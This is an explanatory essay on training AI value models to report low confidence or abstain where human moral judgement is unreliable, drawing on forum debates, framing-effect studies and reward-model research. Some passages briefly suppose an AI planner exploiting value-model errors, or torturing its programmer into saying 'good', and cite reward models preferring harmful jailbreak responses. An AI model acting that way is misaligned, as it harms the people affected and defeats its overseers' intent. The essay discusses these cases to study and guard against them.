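# Training value models to be confident only where human moral judgement is reliable

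## The proposal and the problem it answers

A value model is a function, learned from human judgements, that scores actions or outcomes as better or worse. Reward models, which AI developers use to steer chatbots towards answers that people prefer, are one kind. People judge some cases, and a learning program looks for a function whose scores match those judgements. The function then scores cases that nobody has judged, some of which will look very little like the judged ones. The proposal is to select or train value models so that they are confident only where human moral judgement is reliable, and elsewhere report low confidence or return no verdict. An early statement of the proposal appeared in a forum exchange in April 2015.

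### What the judged cases leave open

Suppose a value model receives only two facts about a being: whether it wants the situation it is in, and whether it is free to leave. In every training case, these are either both true or both false. People judge the situation good for a volunteer who enjoys the work and may quit at any time, and bad for a prisoner in a labour camp. A being bred to want servitude would differ from every training case, because it wants its situation but cannot leave.

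Four rules match every judgement that people gave:

- wanting: a situation is good if the being wants it;
- freedom: a situation is good if the being is free to leave;
- both: a situation is good only if the being wants it and is free to leave;
- either: a situation is good if at least one of the two holds.

| Case | Wants it? | Free to leave? | Wanting | Freedom | Both | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
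| Volunteer (in training) | yes | yes | good | good | good | good |
| Prisoner (in training) | no | no | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| Being bred to want servitude | yes | no | good | bad | bad | good |
| Worker who hates a job but may quit | no | yes | bad | good | bad | good |

Exactly four rules fit the training cases. Two yes-or-no features make four combinations, and a rule calls each combination good or bad, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. The training cases fix the verdict on two of the combinations, which leaves 2² = 4 ways to fill in the other two. Rules like these, which give the same verdicts on all the training cases but different verdicts elsewhere, are rival hypotheses.

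More data of the same sort doesn't help. All four rules would still fit perfectly after ten million more volunteers and prisoners. The usual check, testing the model on judged cases held back from training, wouldn't help either, because those cases come from the same pool and include no bred servants. A good fit is evidence that the model will do well on more volunteers and prisoners, but is no evidence about the servant, who is an edge case, meaning a case that separates features which went together in training or has features the training cases lacked.

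A learning program nevertheless has to end up somewhere, and choosing one model out of several candidates is called model selection. Part of the choice comes from fit. The rest comes from regularisation, which is any preference, beyond fit to the data, that decides which of the fitting models wins. A common recipe is to pick the model *h* that makes

errors of *h* on the judged cases + λ × penalty on *h*

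as small as possible, where the penalty might grow with the complexity of the rule, and the number λ sets how much the penalty counts against errors. In the example all four rules make zero errors. The first term is therefore the same for all of them, and the penalty alone settles what happens to the servant. Somebody who chose the penalty for quite ordinary engineering reasons has, without meaning to, taken a position on the ethics of breeding willing slaves.

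Suppose the program settles on the wanting rule. It then labels both the volunteer's and the servant's situations good, and its output doesn't show that the freedom rule fitted just as well. Confidence, the probability that a model gives to its own answer, is one way to show the difference between the two cases. If the program keeps all four rules and weights them equally, the probability that the volunteer's situation is good is 1, but the probability for the servant's is ½, because only two of the four rules label it good. Confidence is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is right. For example, nine in ten of the answers that a calibrated model gives with 90% confidence are correct. We can check this against human judgements for volunteers and prisoners, but it isn't obvious what to check it against for the servant.

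A designer can also let the model abstain, returning "don't know" instead of a verdict. With a rule to abstain whenever confidence falls below 90%, the four-rule mixture would give verdicts on the volunteer and the prisoner but not on the servant. Abstaining reduces coverage, the share of cases on which the model gives a verdict. If one case in a hundred is an edge case, coverage here is 99%, which seems a small loss unless that one case matters most.

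### The exchange of April 2015

*Concept Safety* (Kaj_Sotala, 2015), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, addresses the worry that an AI might understand the world in a way quite alien to people. A related paper by Sotala starts from the observation that concepts such as well-being or rights have no explicit formal definition that a programmer could write down. Its abstract, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites evidence that the human brain forms concepts by a fairly limited set of rules and suggests that a machine with similar rules could learn similar concepts. The post adds some encouraging examples from software that learns from text. In one, a program trained only to tell valid sentences from invalid ones places words in a space where the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", although it was never explicitly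 taught about gender.

Later work supports this part of the idea. Google DeepMind (2025) compared human and machine concepts using the odd-one-out task, a standard cognitive science test in which one picks the item that does not belong, and then brought the representations inside vision models closer to human ones. The adjusted models were more robust and generalised better. But the task used pictures of cats, sheep and cakes, which people can group as soon as they see them.

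The commenter orthonormal, replying under Kaj_Sotala's post, thought the hard part was instead cases outside the sample. A superhuman AI would probably classify familiar human suffering correctly. But human judgements would leave it a great deal of freedom in classifying something possible only with nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules), or a strategy for manipulating human minds that human minds cannot conceive. Because the AI would be looking for the best action it could find, orthonormal feared that it was likely to find a case where its verdict departs from people's "extrapolated volitions", roughly what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

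Rarity in the training pool or in ordinary life doesn't protect against a value model's errors when a planner searches for the highest-scoring plan. If one of a thousand possible plans involves bred servants, someone who draws plans at random will pick it about once in a thousand draws, so an error in the model's score for it will rarely matter. But a planner that ranks all thousand plans and carries out the top one will pick it every time if the model overrates it by enough.

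One advance orthonormal hoped for, but had not seen, was a clever way to "regularize model selection" so that the chosen models would not include edge cases of this sort.

Kaj_Sotala answered by tentatively describing the problem in terms of dimensions. If an AI's concepts used to have N dimensions and now have N+1, something could meet all the old criteria for "good" and still differ from what people would prefer if they understood the new dimension. In the two-feature example, the number of rules that fit the training cases grows quickly as features are added. Suppose there is a third feature, whether somebody engineered the being's desires, and it is absent from every training case. There are now eight combinations and still only two judged ones, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit, up from four. With a fourth feature the count is 2¹⁴, or 16,384. Even if people had judged all four of the original combinations,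 including the servant's, but always for beings with unengineered desires, the third feature would still leave sixteen rules.

In a rejoinder, orthonormal made much the same point without the arithmetic. An AI capable of superhuman engineering would have "incredibly many" extra degrees of freedom, orthonormal argued, and letting it act on its best guess about human values in such a world would almost surely lead to disaster. The count of rules shows only that human judgements leave the new cases open. For disaster to be almost sure, the learner would also have to favour bad rules among those that fit human judgements, and nobody in the thread argued for that in detail.

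Kaj_Sotala was more hopeful, for two reasons. An AI with a sufficiently human-like design might evaluate the new situation by its old values, in essentially the way a person would, though Sotala conceded that this might require something like a humanoid body. And if current human values really leave open how to deal with nanotechnology, then a wide range of answers is equally good, almost by definition. The second argument holds for cases that human values leave open, but the learner has only human judgements. The examples of volunteers and prisoners don't settle the servant's case, yet people may still have a view about breeding willing slaves, or may form one after an hour's thought. From the training cases alone, a program cannot distinguish a question to which people are indifferent from one that nobody has asked them yet.

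Another commenter in the same thread, Houshalter, raised a rival hypothesis: an AI might learn that "good" is just a word that comes out of the programmer, and torture the programmer into repeating it. Kyre replied that the training set would include pictures and videos of torture labelled "bad". Kyre hoped that, if the set were large and varied enough, the alternative readings of "good" would become extremely contrived and the human one would be the simplest. This is regularisation by simplicity, and it works against Houshalter's example because people can recognise torture and label it. It helps less where nobody can supply the label. In the small example, the wanting rule and the freedom rule lead to opposite verdicts on the servant, but they are equally simple, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer either.

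Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, doubted that the usual standards for selecting models, fit and simplicity, would find human values. He was responding to a more ambitious plan from the commenter jacob_cannell, which was to watch human behaviour and infer the goals that best explain it. Christiano replied that the simplest accurate model of a person is unlikely to be a goal-seeker with some noise added. It will reproduce the many quirks of human thought directly, and whatever part of it is labelled "goals" need not be what the person cares about. He did agree that one could extract something like a map from what a person perceives to the person's answer when asked whether things seem to be going well. A value model trained on judgements is close to that map. Its limit is that selecting for fit and simplicity makes it better at predicting what people would say, including in cases where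 they would be wrong.

Cannell thought the general approach was probably right, but he named a difficulty that simplicity doesn't solve. The most important training data would cover hypothetical future situations, where nobody can test the result.

### Two ways to take the hope

The comment by orthonormal also appeared on a second forum, where a respondent asked whether regularising against edge cases meant having a model that is confident about some moral judgements and unsure about edge cases, or one that doesn't have edge cases in its domain. The respondent liked the general idea, and added that one would ideally be highly confident about how to decide the questions one is unsure about.

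The two readings came in a single sentence, one of them in parentheses, but they describe different machines. On the first reading the value model is a function defined everywhere. Give it the bred servant and it returns a number, say a probability of ½ that the situation is good. On the second reading the function has gaps, and for the servant there is no number to return. (A close relative of this is the conservative concept, a learned category that leaves out atypical members but still admits new ordinary ones.)

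Discarding every answer below a threshold turns the first machine into something like the second. You can't convert the second into the first, because a blank doesn't show which verdict was more probable.

The difference matters once a planner uses the model. Suppose the planner is built to maximise the expected number of good situations and must choose between two plans. One creates 400 volunteers, each in a situation the model rates as good with probability 1. The other creates 1,000 bred servants, each in a situation it rates as good with probability ½. The expected number of good situations is 400 for the first plan and 500 for the second, so the planner breeds the servants. The ½ reflected the model's real uncertainty, but the planner used it only to calculate the expected number. On the first reading, then, low confidence protects nobody unless the planner is also instructed to treat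 doubtful plans with caution.

On the second reading, the servants have no score, so they cannot outscore the alternatives. The designer still has to decide what the planner does with an unscored plan, and it is easy to get this wrong. If the software treats a missing score as zero, the unscored plan ranks highest in an emergency, where every familiar option scores below zero. A missing score must instead prevent the planner from choosing the plan on its own.

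The readings also differ on which cases count as doubtful. One example is a being that wants its situation and is free to leave, but whose desires somebody engineered. The original model has only two features, so all four of its rules rate the situation as good, and a mixture of them does so with full confidence. Uncertainty of the first kind can come only from rules in the learner's set. A model with a restricted domain could decline to judge the case because no training case had engineered desires, whatever the four rules imply, but only if its input shows that the desires were engineered.

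Exclusion also has a weakness, because every new case differs from the training cases in some way, even if only in its date, and a model that excluded everything unfamiliar would cover almost nothing. A person or a learning procedure has to decide which differences matter morally. That decision is itself a judgement about unfamiliar cases, so the difficulty orthonormal described recurs at the border of the domain. The border can err towards exclusion, and wrongly excluding a volunteer usually does less harm than wrongly admitting a servant. This asymmetry is probably the best reason to prefer the second reading where the stakes are high and waiting is possible. Where the planner must act anyway, a rough probability may be more useful than no answer.

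## Where human moral judgements are reliable

A designer who wants a value model to be confident only on the cases that people judge well has to say what judging well means. The reliable domain is the set of cases on which we can trust human moral judgements, and its border moves with the standard of trust. There are at least four standards to choose from:

- stability: the same person gives the same verdict when only the order of the cases, their wording or the day changes;
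- agreement: different people give the same verdict;
- endurance: the person would keep the verdict after learning the relevant facts and thinking the matter through;
- truth: the verdict is correct.

A judgement can pass one of these tests and fail another. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, cites an experiment on two versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Footbridge, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man into its path. When participants read Switch first, 94% found diverting the trolley morally acceptable, but only 78% did when they had read Footbridge first. Most people approve in either order, so agreement is high, but the verdict of roughly one person in six depended on the order. Views on abortion tend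 to be steady but fail on agreement, since people on both sides keep theirs for decades without converging. Villagers who want to burn a woman for causing a hailstorm may be both steady and unanimous, but their verdict fails on endurance because they would abandon it once they learned where hail comes from.

Endurance under reflection is harder to separate from truth. Some philosophers hold that a true moral judgement just is one that would survive ideal reflection, so the two standards are the same. Others think that someone could start from bad enough values, reason without error and still reach false conclusions. orthonormal used endurance as the standard in 2015 when worrying about verdicts that depart from people's extrapolated volitions.

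Stability is much easier to measure than accuracy, but measuring it reveals little about accuracy. Suppose a case has one right verdict, yes or no, and 20% of people would switch verdicts if the wording changed. Each switcher is right under exactly one of the two wordings. If everyone else is right, accuracy averaged over the two wordings is 80% + 10% = 90%. If everyone else is wrong, it is 10%. In general, with a share *s* of switchers, accuracy lies between *s*/2 and 1 − *s*/2. Any instability therefore proves that some verdicts are wrong, but everyone could be wrong even if no one switches.

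### How easily verdicts shift

Most of the experimental evidence concerns stability, because psychologists can test it without knowing the right answer. Later experiments followed the pattern of the disease problem, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. Officials expect a disease to kill 600 people. One group of participants chooses between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600. Another group chooses between 400 deaths for certain and a one-third chance that nobody dies. Both groups have the same options, but 72% of the first group chose the certain one, compared with 22% of the second.

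*Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) describes a test of whether training helps, with 497 participants who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated two trolley cases in random order, on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). One case was always Switch. In the other, somebody either pushed a person into the path of the runaway vehicle (Push) or dropped a person there through a trapdoor (Drop). Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, an effect of *d* = 0.62. Here *d* is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers spread. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

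Wording changed the philosophers' answers about as much as everyone else's. On problems modelled on the disease case, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the text spoke of people dying, against 32% when it spoke of people being saved. For the other participants, the figures were 83% and 43%. Half the participants were told to weigh arguments on both sides and consider other ways of describing each case, and had to wait at least fifteen seconds before answering. They took nearly twice as long as the rest, but their answers shifted just as much. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these very problems, or said they had held a stable opinion beforehand, were no steadier. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two trolley cases alike when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. This shift was larger than that of other philosophers, though the difference between the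 groups could be due to chance. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, later studies have confirmed that moral philosophers are equally open to order effects.

The psychologist David Mandel has suggested a more charitable reading of the disease results, in which people take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200 and "400 will die" to mean at least 400. Their choices would then make sense. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that, if so, the wording should matter just as much in the second problem a person reads. Instead, answers to the second problem moved towards an even split, which looks more like people trying to stay consistent with their first answer. Their experiment is weaker evidence about endurance, because a minute or so with a puzzle is much less than the months of argument that sometimes change a person's mind.

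Relying on general principles doesn't clearly help either. In an earlier study by the same pair, philosophers' support for the doctrine of double effect varied with the order of the cases. The doctrine treats killing as a means as worse than killing as a side effect. The later experiment did not reproduce that result (59% against 62%), but it found a difference on another principle. Of the philosophers who had read Drop, 32% said that harming one person face to face to help several is morally better than doing so at a distance, compared with 22% of those who had read Push.

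Demaree-Cotton proposed using the difference between groups to estimate how often a person's verdict would flip if cases were presented differently. In one experiment from her survey, participants read two versions of a story about a man who lies to sell a defective car, one with a stranger as the buyer and one with a friend. Of those who read the stranger version first, 88% judged lying to the friend worse, compared with 66% of those who read the friend version first. From this 22-point difference, she inferred a 78% chance that the order didn't affect a given participant's judgement. Across the significant effects in her survey, an average of about 80% of judgements were unaffected. She was inclined, with some hesitation, to call this reliable enough for initial trust.

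The gap is only the minimum share of people who switch, because people who switch in opposite directions cancel out. With 88% in one group and 66% in the other, the share of switchers could be from 22% to 46%. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, make the related complaint that differences between groups conceal which people and which judgements are susceptible. Counting switchers requires showing both versions to the same people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four kinds of framing and concluded that the case against the reliability of some moral judgements had become stronger.

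McDonald and colleagues pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants, all comparing a positive wording (lives saved) with an equivalent negative one (lives lost). The average effect between groups was *d* = 0.50. Small studies with small effects seemed to be missing from the journals, and the estimate fell to 0.22 when the researchers corrected for this. If ratings follow a bell curve, 0.22 means that a random person from the group with the favourable wording gives the higher rating about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if wording had no effect. The researchers still think this modest effect counts against trusting moral intuition on its own, and add that how much unreliability is too much depends on the stakes.

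The two surveys disagree partly because they count different things. More than four-fifths of the effects in the pooled analysis come from the disease problem or close variants of it, but Demaree-Cotton left that problem out because asking which programme someone favours is not quite the same as asking which is right. She also expected everyday judgements to be steadier than puzzle judgements, since people hold them more strongly, but said this needed testing. The pooled analysis relies too heavily on one story about an epidemic to settle the matter.

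Asking people the same question on different days gives some evidence, and it does not favour her expectation. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked participants about the same sacrificial dilemmas, in which saving some people means sacrificing others, three times at intervals of six to eight days. Some participants judged the same dilemma differently in different rounds. Such dilemmas are hard by design, but they do not seem to produce unusually unstable judgements. *How stable are moral judgments* (2022), a post about the study on the blog Imperfect Cognitions, reports that agreement between rounds was not unusual compared with other moral questionnaires. Rehren's 2020 master's project, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, compared them directly and found dilemmas about as stable as the items on two standard questionnaires about moral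 attitudes. Changing one's mind after hearing a good argument is not a fault, but reasons did not easily explain the changes in the 2022 study.

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* points out that researchers who survey people's moral preferences to guide an AI nearly always ask only once. A single answer from each person can show disagreement between people, but not whether the same people would answer differently a week later. Answers can also depend on how the question is asked. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues found across six studies with 719 participants that the ranking of two actions can reverse depending on how the judgement is elicited. A model trained on ratings may therefore learn the opposite ranking of two actions from a model trained on direct comparisons.

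Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that framing's effect on the strength of people's intuitions is a problem in its own right, even if framing seldom changes which intuitions they have. It is plainly a problem for a model that has to report confidence. If the designer uses the strength of people's answers as a guide to how confident the model should be, some of that confidence will come from the wording of the survey.

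### Is the border a matter of familiarity?

Several philosophers have tried to say in general where moral judgement becomes unreliable. Edouard Machery argues in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017) that it is unreliable about the kind of case philosophers favour. These cases are unusual, and they separate features that normally occur together, such as violence and bad consequences. Our habits of judgement depend on this connection, so Machery recommends suspending judgement when it is missing. The cases he describes are very similar to edge cases, and suspending judgement about them is close to abstention.

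The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene draws the line between reliable and unreliable judgements slightly differently. He compares moral thinking to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are quick emotional responses, which work well where evolution, culture or personal experience has tuned them by trial and error. Greene thinks it would take a miracle for them to be right on unfamiliar problems, so he advises switching to slow, explicit reasoning. Machery would have a value model give no verdict on the bred servant from the earlier example, whereas Greene would have people work the case out, and a model might then learn from the result. In the experiment with philosophers, asking people to reflect did not make their judgements more stable. That is a small reason for caution about the manual mode, but the experiment did not test the systematic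 weighing of costs and benefits that Greene favours.

In *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations*, a 2019 forum post, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on how machines might learn human values, calls a situation morally distant when it is far from ours in moral terms, whatever its place or date. He suggests that ancient China is further from us in this sense than *Star Wars* is. In his account, a word's usual connotations no longer all apply in distant situations. For example, slavery ordinarily implies coercion and misery, but that implication doesn't hold for a willing slave race.

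Armstrong also notices that only some judgements about such a situation become doubtful. We still know that we don't want to be slaves ourselves, and he sees no point in simply freeing beings who want to serve. It is much less clear whether to alter their desires. Whether to create them in the first place is a separate question, and he thinks there is an initial case against it. Since one situation can involve both reliable and unreliable judgements, a designer who marks whole situations as in or out of the domain will get some of them wrong. It would be better to mark each question about a situation.

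Defenders of judgements about unusual cases reply, with good reason, that these cases are informative because they separate features that usually occur together. A single firm judgement about the bred servant would rule out two of the four rules that fit the volunteers and prisoners. If we discard such judgements because the cases are odd, we lose the labels that would eliminate the most rival hypotheses.

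The experiments give the defenders some support. Pushing a stranger in front of a trolley is no more familiar than diverting the trolley with a switch, but order changed ratings of Push by only *d* = 0.18, compared with 0.62 for Switch. In the experiment that produced the 94% and 78% figures, the share who found pushing the man acceptable was 46% in one order and 48% in the other. People disagreed far more about Footbridge than about Switch, but order affected their answers less. Demaree-Cotton mentions the suggestion that order effects arise only when a scenario's causal structure is ambiguous, and outside ethics, framing effects tend to be weaker when people hold strong attitudes. If the same is true of moral judgements, strong attitudes and clear scenarios may predict stability better than familiarity does. That helps a designer who can ask people about an unfamiliar case, but it is less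 helpful for cases that nobody can describe to them, such as the strategies for manipulating minds that orthonormal had in mind.

Slavery is a harder test of the idea that moral judgements are reliable in familiar cases. It was an ordinary institution for much of recorded history. Free citizens of ancient Athens saw slaves every day, and a value model trained on their judgements would have had plenty of consistent data. It would presumably have passed every check against held-out cases. Judgements about buying a man at the market would have counted as reliable if the standard was that they were stable and that the people asked agreed. A model that abstained only on unfamiliar cases would have been confident about the slave market and unsure about the willing servant.

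Whether endurance would have caught the error depends on how much we idealise the reflection. Aristotle thought about slavery harder than most of his contemporaries, reported that some people held it to be contrary to nature, and defended it anyway. Perhaps he would have changed his mind if he had known more, for instance about the abilities of enslaved people, and had properly considered what their lives were like from the inside. But if endurance means surviving that kind of reflection, the people who labelled the training data could not have reported the result, because nobody had carried it out.

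The example also shows a problem with the appeal to trial and error, because experience tunes a response towards whatever produces the feedback. A slave owner got plenty of feedback about profit, obedience and the opinion of other owners, but the suffering of the slaves did little to correct him. Agreement was also easier to reach because a survey of citizens leaves out the people with most reason to object. Familiarity can be evidence that a learner has enough data to predict a population's verdicts, but to trust those verdicts we also need to know whose they are and whether the harm done to others could have changed them. Armstrong accepts a version of this limit. His project tries to work out the values of a specific person at a specific time, and he treats whose values to include as a further choice.

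### Firm judgements that collide

Moral judgements that each look solid can still be inconsistent as a set. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved this for several sets of judgements about populations, and *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) applies his results to machines.

This example uses four populations, with made-up numbers for how well each life goes. A life at 100 is very good, and a life at 1, 2 or 3 is barely worth living.

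- A: one million people at 100.
- A+: the same million at 101, plus 200 million others at 1.
- B: 201 million people at 2.
- Z: 201 million people at 3.

| Comparison | Principle behind it |
|---|---|
| A+ is no worse than A | Making everyone better off and adding lives worth living does not make things worse |
| B is at least as good as A+ | Equality at a low level beats a few very good lives beside enough slightly worse ones |
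| Z is better than B | If two populations are the same size and everyone in one, an equal population, is better off than anyone in the other, it is better |
| A is at least as good as Z | Some population of very happy people is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living |

Each principle is intuitively appealing, and each might get wide support in a survey. But together they imply that Z is better than B, B is at least as good as A+, A+ is at least as good as A, and A is at least as good as Z. This is a cycle, so no value model that ranks all outcomes from worst to best can satisfy all four principles. The conflict doesn't depend on the figure of 200 million, because the principles allow the populations to be as large as necessary.

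Eckersley proposes reading such results as theorems about uncertainty. Suppose the model spreads its probability over possible rankings. Every consistent ranking violates at least one of the four comparisons, so the four probabilities of violation must add up to at least 1, and the largest must be at least ¼. A consistent model therefore can't be more than 75% confident in each of the four comparisons at once. For a circle of *n* comparisons, the largest probability of violation must be at least 1/*n*. If the model can instead treat populations as incomparable, it must do so for at least two of the four pairs, because if only one pair were incomparable, the other three comparisons would together imply a ranking of that pair.

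Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about lives should always be uncertain about the best action in some cases. He argues that training on human feedback does not avoid the problem, because the same tension will appear when supervisors choose between pairs of outcomes. Giving up a principle would resolve the tension. Some philosophers accept that a large enough population of barely good lives would be better than any population of very happy people, which breaks the circle at its last step. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build that answer into a machine while people are so unsure and divided.

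The argument is sound, but the bound shows only that a model can't be confident of all four comparisons, not which of them to doubt. Someone with a decisive reason to reject one principle could be certain of the other three without contradiction. The theorem does rule out building a reliable domain by testing judgements one at a time and keeping all those that pass.

### When our values leave the answer open

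Kaj_Sotala claims that questions our values leave open have many equally good answers. This claim rests partly on the idea that reward and experience seem to shape much of what people value. An AI could extend human values differently from how humans would have, without extending them worse. Eckersley's scheme has separate symbols for "equally good" and "incomparable", a distinction that bears on Kaj_Sotala's claim.

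Slightly improving one side is a simple way to tell a tie from an unresolved question. Suppose robots without feelings could do the same work as a race of bred servants, and someone can't decide which arrangement would be better. If the two were exactly equal, giving the servants slightly nicer meals should make breeding them the better choice. Hardly anyone who was undecided would accept that. They were undecided because the considerations on each side are hard to compare, and better meals don't change that.

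Sotala could reply that the argument concerns questions that stay open even after people have considered all the facts and arguments. It has some force for those questions, since our values would give us no grounds for complaint whichever way the AI went. But a value model learns from judgements that people make before they have considered everything. Malleable values make this problem worse, because people who had grown up with bred servants might approve of them as calmly as the Athenians approved of slavery.

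An open question can also have a catastrophic answer. Imagine that engineers learn to copy dying people's minds into computers, with some loss of memory and small changes of character. If the copies are still the same people, the technology has nearly abolished death. If they are not, a society that adopts it universally has let everyone die and replaced them with good imitations. Our present values don't clearly determine which description is right, but it would be odd to tell the people queuing for the procedure that both answers are equally good. Armstrong prefers prudence in such situations, and would treat them as bad by default until further reflection shows they are acceptable. Waiting also does harm, because people keep dying in the meantime.

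## Three reasons for low confidence: ignorance, disagreement and human error

A value model could reasonably report low confidence for three reasons. It may be unable to predict what people would say because nobody has judged anything similar (ignorance). It may correctly predict that people would give different answers (disagreement). Or nearly everyone would give the same answer, but that answer is unreliable, perhaps because it changes with the order of the questions (human error).

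More labels reduce ignorance. Where people disagree, more labels only measure the disagreement more exactly, and the designer still has to decide whose answer counts. Where people judge wrongly, more labels of the same sort do harm, because they make the model more confident in a bad verdict.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists similar problems with preference data: label noise, ambiguous preferences, and distribution shift, where the trained system produces responses unlike those that people judged. Distribution shift causes ignorance, and ambiguous preferences cause disagreement. But "label noise" covers both annotators who make mistakes and annotators who disagree, and the word "noise" suggests that mistakes cancel out when enough people answer, which isn't true of a mistake that nearly everyone makes.

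The EA Forum's *Moral uncertainty* defines moral uncertainty as uncertainty about how to act when one isn't certain of any one moral theory. This is different from all three reasons for low confidence. Someone can be torn between utilitarianism, which judges acts by total well-being, and a theory based on rights, and still be sure that the labour camp is wrong, since both theories condemn it. A pollster could know exactly what people would say about the bred servant and have no idea which theory is right. Ecoffet and Lehman apply the idea of moral uncertainty to learning agents in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, because rewarding an agent for following a single theory would ignore how widely people disagree about morality.

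In AI, "moral uncertainty" also has a narrower use. LessWrong's *Moral uncertainty* applies the term to an agent with an uncertain utility function, and adds that some conceivable observation must be able to resolve the uncertainty. *Safer Value Learning Through Uncertainty* (2020) describes such an agent, which maximises average value over all the value functions it still considers possible. But a value model observes only human verdicts, which can settle what people say but not whether they are right, unless the designer adds another kind of evidence.

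### Splitting the uncertainty

There is a standard way to separate ignorance from disagreement. A designer trains several models on the same data and compares their answers. For a yes-or-no question, the uncertainty in a probability *p* is its entropy, measured in bits:

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

This is 0 when *p* is 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at *p* = ½. The entropy of the models' average answer then splits into two parts:

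H(average *p*) = average of H(*p*) + disagreement between the models

The left-hand side is the predictive entropy, or total uncertainty. The average of H(*p*), called the expected entropy, is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if we knew which model to believe. The last term, the mutual information, is how much we would learn about the answer by finding out which model to believe. Depeweg and colleagues formalised this split in 2018, according to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026). The mutual information is zero when the models agree. Disagreement between models is a sign of ignorance, and *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) explains that further data can reduce it. Disagreement between people shows up in the expected entropy instead.

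Suppose two models estimate the probability that a person would call an act acceptable. The numbers are made up, and there are three acts:

- breeding servants who want to serve, for which there are no labels;
- giving the only available kidney to the younger of two patients, on which people split evenly;
- telling a white lie, which 95% of people accept if a survey asks about it first, but only 55% accept if it follows a question about perjury. The training survey always asked about it first.

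| Act | Model 1 | Model 2 | Total (bits) | Expected entropy | Disagreement between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breeding servants | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Kidney to the younger patient | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| White lie | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

For the servants, the average answer is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each model has little uncertainty (0.29 bits), so the other 0.71 bits come from their disagreement, which labels would help resolve. For the kidney, the models agree that people are divided. For the white lie, both kinds of uncertainty are low. Both models have predicted the survey correctly, and nothing in their data shows that the other order would have produced 55%. A system that abstains when the entropy is above half a bit will abstain on the servants and the kidney and give a confident verdict on the lie.

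The split can also fail to separate ignorance from disagreement. It gives the same result for two models that both output 0.5 for lack of data as for two that output 0.5 because they have learned that people are divided. And if both models happened to learn the wanting rule, they would agree about the servants and the split wouldn't detect their ignorance. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) reports that these entropy measures behave questionably in a number of settings.

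### Disagreement hidden in a single score

The split needs models that give a probability for each answer. A typical reward model instead gives each response a single score, and training adjusts the scores to predict which of two responses people prefer:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Responses A and B get equal scores if people split evenly between them, but also if everyone finds them equally good. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) explains that training absorbs the disagreement by shrinking the margin between the two scores.

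Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information hidden context: anything that affects people's answers but isn't part of the model's input. In their example, users of a college admissions chatbot compare answers with and without information about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are well off and lose 1 point each because the information is a slight nuisance, while the other 20% gain 20 points each. The average user gains 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points, yet the answer with the information loses 80% of its comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training ranks options by Borda count, the average share of comparisons an option wins against the alternatives, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

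Their remedy, distributional preference learning, is to predict a range of scores for each response. In one version, the model gives each response a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that A beats B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. A response that some people love and others hate should get a large σ. Another version spreads probability over a fixed list of possible scores.

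They tested the method on a dataset in which annotators had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The model was not told which was which. They then measured how much of the variation in scores depended on the response itself, and attributed the rest to hidden context. With the mean-and-deviation version, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined, which showed that the method had detected the conflict between the two criteria.

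The ranges also helped reduce the preference for harmful responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. Given pairs of responses to jailbreaks, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response in 25% of pairs. The version with a list of scores preferred it in 32%, but only 13% when the researchers scored each response by the 1st percentile of its range. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness judgements was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

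This shows disagreement but not ignorance. Siththaranjan and colleagues say the ranges don't represent uncertainty from limited data and needn't narrow even with infinite data. The width of the range for the bred servant would be as much of a guess as its middle.

A wide range also doesn't show why answers vary, since hidden context includes one person's inconsistency as well as differences between people. Even the width is hard to interpret, because different combinations of mean and variance can imply the same preferences, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling* points out for reward models that output both. In the formula, A wins 84% of the time whether the difference between the means and the square root are both 1 or both 2.

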